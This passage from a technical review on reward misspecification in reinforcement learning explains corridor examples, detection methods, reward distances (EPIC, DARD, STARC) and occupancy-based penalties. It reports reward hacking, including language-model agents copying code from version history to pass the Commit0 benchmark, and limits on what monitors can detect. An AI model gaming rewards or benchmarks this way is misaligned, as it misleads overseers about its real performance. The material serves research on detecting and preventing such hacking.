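| One-time reward | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| One-time reward minus frequency | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
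| One-time reward minus frequency, with novelty bonus | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |

The one-time reward helped a great deal in Minigrid, a little in Crafter and not at all in Montezuma's Revenge. Subtracting the frequency helped further in two games but made agents in Crafter perform worse than with the original similarity reward, because they have to drink repeatedly to survive and the subtraction penalises this repetition.

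With the novelty bonus added, the new map of rewards in Montezuma's Revenge showed rewards concentrated on key locations and very little reward for falling off cliffs. The score was well above that of the novelty bonus alone. But in Minigrid the combination was barely better than the novelty bonus, and in Crafter it was still worse than no extra reward.

### Corners, resets and short tests

Resets can hide an agent's tendency to get stuck. Co-Reyes and colleagues, whose salad-making agents got stuck in corners under a correct reward, also mapped the visits of agents trained with shaped rewards to make an axe in a grid with inner walls. Finishing earned a reward of 100, and picking up a needed object earned 1. Distance-based shaping also subtracted 0.01 per step for each unit of distance to the next subgoal. Without resets, agents trained with this shaping spent much of their time in the corners.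 Resetting them after each success, or after 200 steps, spread their visits more evenly.

The agents that stayed in the corners had probably stalled, though the researchers take their behavior as a sign that agents can exploit shaped rewards. On the eight-by-eight grid, the distance penalty can't exceed 0.14 per step, while the reward for an axe is 100. An agent that made one axe every 100 steps would therefore do much better than one that stayed in a corner.

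Whatever the cause, a test that uses only short episodes can miss the problem. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting stuck in any 200 steps and can't free itself. In 200-step tests it looks 99% reliable, because each reset frees it. If it runs 100 times as long without resets, it has a 63% chance of getting stuck. An agent that will run continuously therefore needs at least some long tests without resets. The maps are only indirect evidence that short tests can miss the problem, because they record visits during training, when resets also change what the agent learns. A more direct test would run one trained policy with and without resets.

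Movement in the surroundings can have a similar effect. When objects moved or appeared at random during training, the success rate without resets rose from 0% to 70%. In another task, the visit entropy of a randomly acting agent rose from 6.2 to 8.6 nats as other workers moved about more. Part of that rise must come from the workers, because the agent's own position on 64 squares can contribute at most 4.2 nats.

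Evenly spread visits don't guarantee success either. A shaping reward that rewarded only the first contact with each object produced some of the most even visits without resets. Yet in one sample run, an agent trained with it picked up a piece of metal and kept dropping it and picking it up until time ran out. In another, the agent picked up an axe and stood still. According to the paper, dropping an object carried a penalty of 100, so the reward doesn't explain the first agent's loop. A map of positions would not show the loop, since the agent can repeat it without changing position.

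### Tests of detection

These two studies use visit maps to illustrate failures, but neither tests whether a reviewer could find the fault from the map. Seven other studies test detection, but their detectors use actions, text or rewards rather than counts of visited states.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the oldest of these papers, describes four environments with misspecified rewards. More capable agents often exploited the errors more, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. The paper therefore proposes an anomaly-detection task, in which a detector is given a trusted policy and an unknown one and must decide whether the unknown one is behaving aberrantly. Its baseline detectors measure how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the states that the unknown policy reaches, using standard distances such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

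The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one subtask. Each subtask had only 10 to 23 policies, so the scores are rough. With five bad policies and five acceptable ones, for example, reversing the order of one pair changes the score by 4 percentage points.

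Comparing actions would expose the trapped agent in the corridor, because it waits in cell 4 where a trusted policy steps right. But small differences in action can add up to large differences in the states visited, as the insulin doses did in the diabetes simulator. Suppose an agent passes a side door 100 times per run, and the room behind it has no exit. The trusted policy goes through the door 0.1% of the time and the trained policy 2%. Their actions at the door are almost the same, yet the trained agent ends up in the room in 87% of runs and the trusted one in 10%. A comparison of states would show this difference. It would miss the agent that keeps dropping its metal, though, unless the record included what the agent was holding.

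Recent work on language-model agents also compares actions. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use a language model to summarise each action in general terms, then place the summaries on a plane so that similar actions lie close together. For each group of agents $g$ and point $p$, they calculate

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the density of the group's actions and $K$ is the number of groups. High values mark actions that one group takes unusually often, and a person then reads examples and decides whether anything is wrong.

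This led them to a previously unknown fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Agents running the model MiniMax-M2.5 were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12.5 percentage points each.

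In tests on Commit0 and two other benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Without the comparison between groups, the averages were 1, 62 and 4, so the comparison clearly helped on only the second benchmark. The counts include only actions from the group known to contain the fault, which also made the reviewer's search easier.

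Looking at local differences matters because an exploit can be rare. In one of these tests, the exploit made up only 79 of 4,006 actions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model can exploit an error while its overall divergence from the original model barely changes.

Comparing records also helps when the detector is a language model. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 synthetic records of coding work, 249 of them harmless. GPT-5.2, the best of the models they tested in January 2026, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it saw several together. F1 penalises false alarms as well as missed hacks. Hacks were easier to pick out when a larger share of the group was harmless. *RH-Detect* (2026) has since combined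 eleven public datasets, with 92,761 entries, to test language models as detectors across different kinds of reward hacking.

Two of the other studies look for a shift from a model's earlier behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) flags responses that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation, compared with responses from the model before reinforcement learning. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward that would explain the change in behaviour, then inspects that reward for signs of hacking. The last of the seven, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), studies conventional agents. It ran automated detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, but the detector it describes relies on reward statistics.

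A large change in which states a policy visits is not necessarily bad. In small grid worlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared the occupancy measures of a safe policy, a policy trained on a flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. Often, no penalty for departing from the safe policy's visits could rule out the policy trained on the flawed reward and still favour the one trained on the true reward.

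*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a more general limit for language models trained on rewards from an automatic checker. Suppose the checker accepts the same answers in two cases, but all of them are correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on what the checker accepts, so both cases can produce identical prompts, answers, rewards and updates. A deterministic monitor that sees only this record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The corridor agent's log has the same limitation, because its visits and learned rewards would look the same if the designer had wanted the agent to wait in cell 4.

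## How can a wrong reward be told from an agent that failed to learn?

Two copies of the corridor differ only in the reward for cell 4, which is 0.05 per step in one and 0.005 in the other. In both, the trained agent walks to cell 4 and waits there until the run ends, so the two visit maps are identical.

| | Cell 4 pays 0.05 | Cell 4 pays 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 100 steps spent in cell 4 | 96% | 96% |
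| Learned return for staying forever | 4.80 | 0.48 |
| Learned return for going straight to the goal | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A value of 0.05 means the reward is at fault, while 0.005 means the agent has stalled and better training could fix that. According to Leike and colleagues, one advantage of learning the reward separately from the policy is that engineers can tell these two faults apart.

An agent's failure to learn is easy to mistake for the effect of a wrong reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students raise the reward for falling into a pit to +5. The agent ends up in a pit with all ten random seeds, which looks like reward hacking. But the best policy under the edited reward still goes to the goal and has a return of 6.38, while reaching a pit is worth only about 4.0. The agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth, because the pit is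 closer to the start and ends the episode.

### Scoring two runs

The simplest test compares the run in which the agent got stuck with a run in which a person or another agent finished the task. Each run's score is its total learned reward, computed with the discount factor from training. If the successful run scores higher, the agent could have earned more learned reward by copying it, so training failed to optimize the learned reward. If the stuck run scores higher, the learned reward ranks getting stuck above that particular success, and a better algorithm will help only if some other successful run scores higher still.

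A slow demonstration can therefore give the wrong answer. With a reward of 0.005 in cell 4, a run that takes 80 steps to reach the goal scores 0.45, less than the 0.48 for staying, although a direct run scores 0.95. The test should use the fastest successful run available.

The trapped run also has to be long enough to show whether waiting overtakes the direct route. With 0.05 in cell 4, waiting overtakes it at the 27th step, but after 20 recorded steps it has earned only 0.71, so the reward looks harmless. Leaving out the discount makes the reward look at fault when it isn't. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted sum for waiting at 0.005 per step is 4.98, against about 1 for finishing. If chance affects the outcome of a run, both scores should be averages over many runs that all start from the same state.

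If a successful run scores higher than the agent's run, the reward function did not cause the trap the agent is in, but it may still create others. Suppose cell 4 gives a reward of 0.05, but the agent has stalled in cell 2, where it earns nothing. The successful run scores 0.99 and the agent scores 0, so the engineer correctly concludes that training has failed. After better training, the agent reaches cell 4 and stays there to collect the reward.

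### When nobody has finished the task

When there is no successful run to score, a picture or description of the goal may be enough. The reward model can score the goal state, and the trapped run shows the reward for each step in the trap. If cell 4 gives 0.05 per step, staying there from then on has a return of 5. The goal gives 1, so staying would have the higher return even if the goal were in the next cell. If cell 4 gives 0.005, staying has a return of 0.5, and finishing has a higher return if the goal is at most 69 steps away. This calculation assumes that the states in between give no reward, but it needs only a rough estimate of the distance.

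Comparing the returns of two failed runs can also expose a bad reward if everyone agrees which run is worse, and it doesn't require training an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this check to published reward functions for self-driving cars, using one run in which the car crashes and one in which it stays where it is. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return.

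In a small simulated task, the best policy can be computed directly. *Value iteration* does this by updating each state's value from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing. *Q-Learning Lab* used this method and found that the goal was still the better choice. Value iteration needs a complete table of states and transitions, which few realistic tasks have.

An automatic alarm takes less effort but is cruder. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes the reward function, and a program warns it if the mean reward is above 0.5 while fewer than 20% of runs succeed. Applied to the corridor's total reward over 100 steps, this rule separates the two cases, because the stalled agent's total is only 0.48 and the other agent's is 4.80. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the stalled agent's total rises to 4.98 and sets off the alarm too. The paper calls its rule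 a heuristic and reports false alarms in some environments.

### Changing one part of the training

Another way to find the fault is to keep the reward fixed and start the agent near the goal, where the goal is easy to discover. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 5 can step into the goal for a return of 0.99. If the reward in cell 4 is 0.05, the agent can earn 4.95 by turning round and waiting there, so the best policy is to walk away from the goal. If the reward is 0.005, waiting there earns only 0.495, and the best policy is to finish. Finishing from cell 5 is not enough to show that the reward is right, because the agent may never have tried cell 4, so it also has to finish from its usual starting state.

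*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used nearby starts without retraining. Its agent had to find and eat apples, and planned by trying out possible futures in a learned simulator and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. If the agent stopped just short of an apple, the researchers could start the simulator from that point, move closer by hand and watch whether the predicted reward went up. They could also look at the plans the agent had rejected. In one run, the agent turned away from a visible apple. It had considered a plan that went to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it, so the search did not cause the mistake.

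To test whether the agent missed a better policy, the engineer can retrain with more exploration or a different learning algorithm, and should track both the learned return and the success rate. If both rise, the original agent had failed to learn. If only the learned return rises, the reward is more likely to be wrong. If neither changes, the test is inconclusive, because the new agent may have got stuck in the same place. Repeating the training with new random seeds has the same weakness, as the ten agents in the pit show.

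It also helps to check that the training code works at all. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) argue that realistic benchmarks are slow and unreliable and cannot isolate failures. They offer simple tasks that each test one aspect of a reward-learning or imitation algorithm. Performance on these tasks depended heavily on implementation details. If an algorithm fails a task with a known answer, that failure gives little reason to suspect the reward.

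### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

The opposite mistake is to trust a reward because an agent trained alongside it does well. The agent learned from a reward that kept changing, and the final version may work only in the states the agent now visits. Training a new agent from scratch on the frozen final reward tests whether that reward is enough to learn the task. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, several rewards failed this test badly.

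McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on retraining in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from artificial preferences based on the true reward. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

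More training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. The researchers suspect that the better first agent supplied mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy behaviour that a new agent starts with. This result doesn't show whether the learned reward still gave fast running the highest return. Scoring the first agent's runs with the frozen reward would help settle that. If they score higher than the new agent's runs, the new agent has failed to learn.

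A second experiment avoids the ambiguity, because McKinney and colleagues computed the new policy directly from the frozen reward instead of training it. The environment had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave parts of it falsely high rewards. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. Networks tend to make different errors where they have no data, so averaging reduces the falsely high rewards.

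Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found an even larger gap in a maze. They used an adversarial method to learn two rewards from demonstrations. The agents trained alongside these rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the frozen rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

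The length of retraining matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, corrected rewards mostly still worked with new seeds and longer training, but the paper advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. This suggests that some errors may remain after the repair and do damage only once an agent has trained long enough to exploit them.

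### Distances between reward functions

All of these tests involve an agent or its runs. A distance between reward functions compares the learned reward directly with a reference reward, so an agent's failure to learn cannot affect the result. The distance must ignore differences that don't matter, such as scaling and potential-based shaping.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

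$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another. If someone adds shaping to $R$, the added potentials cancel in this formula, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

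$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

For a reward $f(s)$ that depends only on the present state, the standard form reduces to $\gamma\,(f(s') - \mathbb{E}[f(S)])$, so in the corridor we can correlate the two lists of cell rewards. If the data cover all the cells evenly, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.025 when the reward in cell 4 is 0.05, and 0.0025 when it is 0.005. A reward of 0.05 in cell 4 traps the agent completely, even though the distance is close to zero.

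Gleave and colleagues do prove that the EPIC distance limits regret in true return:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ is large if the policies visit transitions that are rare in the data. For the corridor with 0.05 in cell 4, the limit comes to about 315, far more than any policy there can lose. The weakness is partly deliberate. EPIC ignores how the environment works so that its verdict can carry over to other environments, and it would give the same 0.025 if the goal paid 1 per step forever, in which case the error does no harm.

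The coverage distribution matters even more when the reward is wrong in only one place. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matched the maze's true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4 under the true reward.

| Data used for the comparison | EPIC distance of Mirage from the true reward |
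|---|---|
| An expert's runs | 0.00005 |
| Runs with random actions | 0.017 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

The expert's route avoided the spot, and the randomly acting agent seldom got around the wall. With data from either one, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than a preference-learned reward that trained agents well. A distance can reveal a wrongly rewarded state only if the data include that state. The mixed policy's data exposed the error because the policy got around the wall and then wandered.

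EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen, because it pairs states at random. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its output there is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment, which keeps nearly all the transitions realistic.

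On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, agents trained on a learned reward fitted to numerical labels reached a return of 82.3, while agents trained on one fitted to preferences reached only 32.8. With data from random actions, the EPIC distance wrongly placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the label reward). The DARD distance correctly placed the label reward closer (0.050 against 0.064). DARD works poorly when rewards barely change from one step to the next, because it then measures mostly noise.

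STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), by Skalse and colleagues, also takes the environment into account. In addition to scaling and shaping, it removes redistribution among the possible outcomes of an action, so its distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. One version picks any policy $\pi$ and replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

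which is the advantage under $\pi$. It then scales both results to length 1 and measures how far apart they are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance to give a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. The paper puts unrelated rewards near 0.5, although with ordinary straight-line distance they come out at 0.71.

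With "always step right" as $\pi$, the STARC distance between the corridor's learned reward and the true reward is 0.69 when cell 4 gives a reward of 0.05, so the two are nearly unrelated. When cell 4 gives 0.005, the distance is 0.08. STARC separates the two corridors much better than EPIC because it takes into account that the agent receives the goal reward only once but can wait in cell 4 indefinitely.

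Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In larger tasks the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. On a simulated arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The order of the five rewards they tested was still correct.

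All three distances need a reference reward. In benchmarks, researchers can use the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards, since a result that different methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods use the same data, because they may share the same error.

### Rankings as a substitute for the true reward

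Accuracy on held-out data is a poor substitute for a reference because, as the bound by Fluri, Lang and colleagues shows, a low average error guarantees little. If cell 4 made up one in a thousand of the recorded states, an error of 0.05 there would add only 0.00005 to the average, but the agent would still be trapped.

People can often rank whole runs even if they cannot write down a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to extend the two-run test to many pairs. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

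$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and in the learned returns, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the learned returns, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

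Suppose a person ranks four corridor runs from best to worst: finishing directly, finishing after a ten-step wait in cell 0, staying in cell 4 and staying in cell 0. With a reward of 0.05 in cell 4, the learned returns are 0.99, 0.89, 4.80 and 0. They match the person's order for four of the six pairs and reverse it for two, so the coefficient is 0.33. With a reward of 0.005, all six pairs match and the coefficient is 1. Without the run that stays in cell 4, it would be 1 with either reward. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting runs that differ in kind, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. They prove that shaping is guaranteed not to change the coefficient only if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

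In a test of the coefficient, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid task about eating and drinking. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing, this time with an expert's real preferences. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

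*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted which rewards would produce preferred agents only above a certain number of preferences. The paper's experiments collected at most 40, and it concludes that the coefficient probably helped little. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. A reward trained that way needs to be checked against a separate set of rankings, because it was trained to score well on the original set.

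### Looking inside the reward model

If a reward fails one of these tests, engineers can inspect the model to see what its output depends on. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made such maps for a reward model that compares the images before and after a step. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block. Applying this rule requires the first image to locate the block, but the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second.

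The researchers guessed that the model gave a reward of 1 whenever the image contained no goal block, and tested this with edited images. Removing the block produced a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached anything. With two blocks, the reward was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them. Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even with two goals. The faulty rule would have mattered if the agent could have removed the blocks without reaching them, so an odd saliency map is a reason to run more tests but is not conclusive.

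Harmless shaping can also make a reward hard to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the potential that makes a reward as simple as possible, for example with most of its values near zero, and plot the result. In a ten-by-ten grid, this method recovered a plain reward at the goal from shaped versions, including randomly shaped ones. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations still looked noisy afterwards. Since the method had removed shaping elsewhere, the noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. The method would not fully remove the corridor's error either, because no potential turns the learned reward into the true one.

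*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward function through pairs of runs. The program takes part of an agent's run, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and shows the average reward of each. It searches for pairs that are short and similar but differ clearly in reward. The test, set in a simulated burning building with people to rescue, used a neural network in place of human readers. After learning from the pairs, the network predicted rewards for new runs better than before, though still imperfectly.

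Average reward per step can hide a trap. With a reward of 0.05 in cell 4, the trapped run averages 0.048 per step over 100 steps, while the successful run averages 0.15 over seven. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that the reward favours finishing, although the agent earns more in total by staying (4.8 against 1.05).

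## Can limiting or relabelling the states an agent visits contain the fault?

Engineers who suspect that a learned reward is wrong somewhere can sometimes contain the error without finding it. They can keep the agent close to behaviour they trust, so that it seldom reaches states where the reward might be wrong, or they can let it visit those states and ask people to judge what it does.

### Rewards that hold on familiar ground

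The data for a reward model usually come from one policy, often the one that training starts from. If the model fits these data well, its output correlates with the true reward in the states that this policy visits. The data don't correct the model's errors in other states.

Handwritten rewards fail in the same way. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among human drivers, but this no longer holds when automated cars block the on-ramps.

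Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this pattern. They call a learned reward $\hat R$ a *correlated proxy* if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero over the visits of a base policy:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\hat R - J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}} \cdot \frac{R - J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes it an average reward per step. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward over the base policy's visits. The values of $\hat R$ in states that the base policy never enters do not affect $r$. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\hat R$ has a lower true return than the base policy.

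In the corridor, a simple base policy steps right half the time and otherwise waits. Over this policy's visits, the learned reward, which gives 0.05 in cell 4, has a correlation of 0.997 with the true reward. But the best policy under the learned reward stays in cell 4 and has a true return of 0, while the base policy gets 0.89.

### A stricter standard

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in an earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order, and *unhackable* otherwise. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

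The proof is easiest for agents that can choose a policy by flipping a weighted coin at the start of a run. Take one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. By changing the coin's weight, the agent can get any expected return between theirs. Suppose a third policy is as good as a coin that picks the best policy 60% of the time under the learned reward, but only 40% of the time under the true reward. A fair coin then gets more true reward than the third policy but less learned reward, so the rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank the policies the same way. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't change the result.

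There are less trivial cases when the agent has only a finite list of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe because cleaning the attic alone then ranks above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a policy with low learned reward and high true reward as a failure, although training would hardly ever find such a policy. They conclude that engineers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the policies or limiting the optimisation.

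### A lower bound on the true reward

A correlation over familiar states is a much weaker requirement, but it still gives a guarantee if the agent's visits stay similar enough to the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

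The left-hand side is the gain in true return over the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the gain in learned return, which an engineer can measure. The second is the most that could be spurious. It grows with $1-r^2$, the share of the learned reward's variation that the true reward does not account for, and with the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

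This is 0 if both policies have the same occupancy measure, and infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does.

To derive the bound, standardise both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's visits, and call them $Z$ and $\hat Z$. The difference $\hat Z - rZ$ is the part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't explain. It has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. Its mean under the new policy is therefore due entirely to the change in visits, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it:

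$$\sum (\hat Z - rZ)(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{base}}) \le \sqrt{\sum \mu_{\text{base}}(\hat Z - rZ)^2 \cdot \sum \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{base}})^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}}} = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Rearranging gives the bound. Its right-hand side can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, a multiplier that is 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and only 0.27 for 0.5. A weak correlation is therefore not an advantage, despite the factor $1/r$ in the bound.

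Nobody can maximise the true return directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the bound. Dropping the constants leaves

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The corridor's rewards depend only on the cell, so the bound also holds for visits to states rather than state-action pairs. On the corridor's usual scale of total returns, $\lambda$ is 0.67.

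| Policy | True return | Learned return | Penalty | Learned return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy: steps right half the time | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Stays in cell 4 | 0 | 4.80 | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The penalty removes the trap. The agent that stays in cell 4 loses 0.887 in true return, just under the bound of 0.888. In training, the algorithm applies the penalty at each step, in proportion to the visit ratio that a classifier estimates. For the trapped agent, this subtracts almost exactly 0.05 from the reward for each step in cell 4. But the penalised score also ranks the slow base policy above the direct route, even though the direct route is better.

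The formula for $\lambda$ is also hard to use in practice because it contains $r$, the correlation with the true reward. Engineers can't calculate $r$ without knowing the true reward, so they have to guess it or try several weights.

### Similar actions, different states

Engineers who fine-tune language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions rather than visits to states. In many tasks that isn't enough. In the diabetes simulator, for example, the learned reward prioritizes the cost of treatment, and the trained policy gives slightly smaller insulin doses whose effects add up over the 5,760 steps of a run. A penalty on actions stays small even when the patient reaches a dangerous glucose level, because it only compares the doses given at that level, while a penalty on visits directly penalizes reaching it.

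Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For almost any penalty on differences in action probabilities, however strong, they can construct a task in which some policy raises the penalised score and lowers the true return. The base policy leaves a good state for a bad one with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the harmful policy does so with twice that probability. With $\gamma = 0.999$, these probabilities are only 0.1% and 0.2%, but in runs that start in the good state, the harmful policy cuts the discounted share of time spent there from about a half to about a third. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes the difference in actions arbitrarily small while barely changing the difference in visits.

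The size of the penalty also depends on the choice of divergence. If the trained policy visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the base policy does, the penalty per visit is 4.6 (the logarithm of the ratio) under the KL divergence and 99 under the chi-squared divergence.

### What the penalties achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on four simulated control tasks and a language model. The figures below are median true rewards over five random seeds, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

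| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato grid | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| State-only penalty, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
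| State-only penalty, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State-action penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| State-action penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The glucose results fit the theory best. Without a penalty, the true reward falls from the base policy's −72.6 to −599.0. An action penalty prevents this collapse, but the true reward still ends at −74.8, slightly below the base policy. The state-action penalty raises it to −47.6, which closes 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward.

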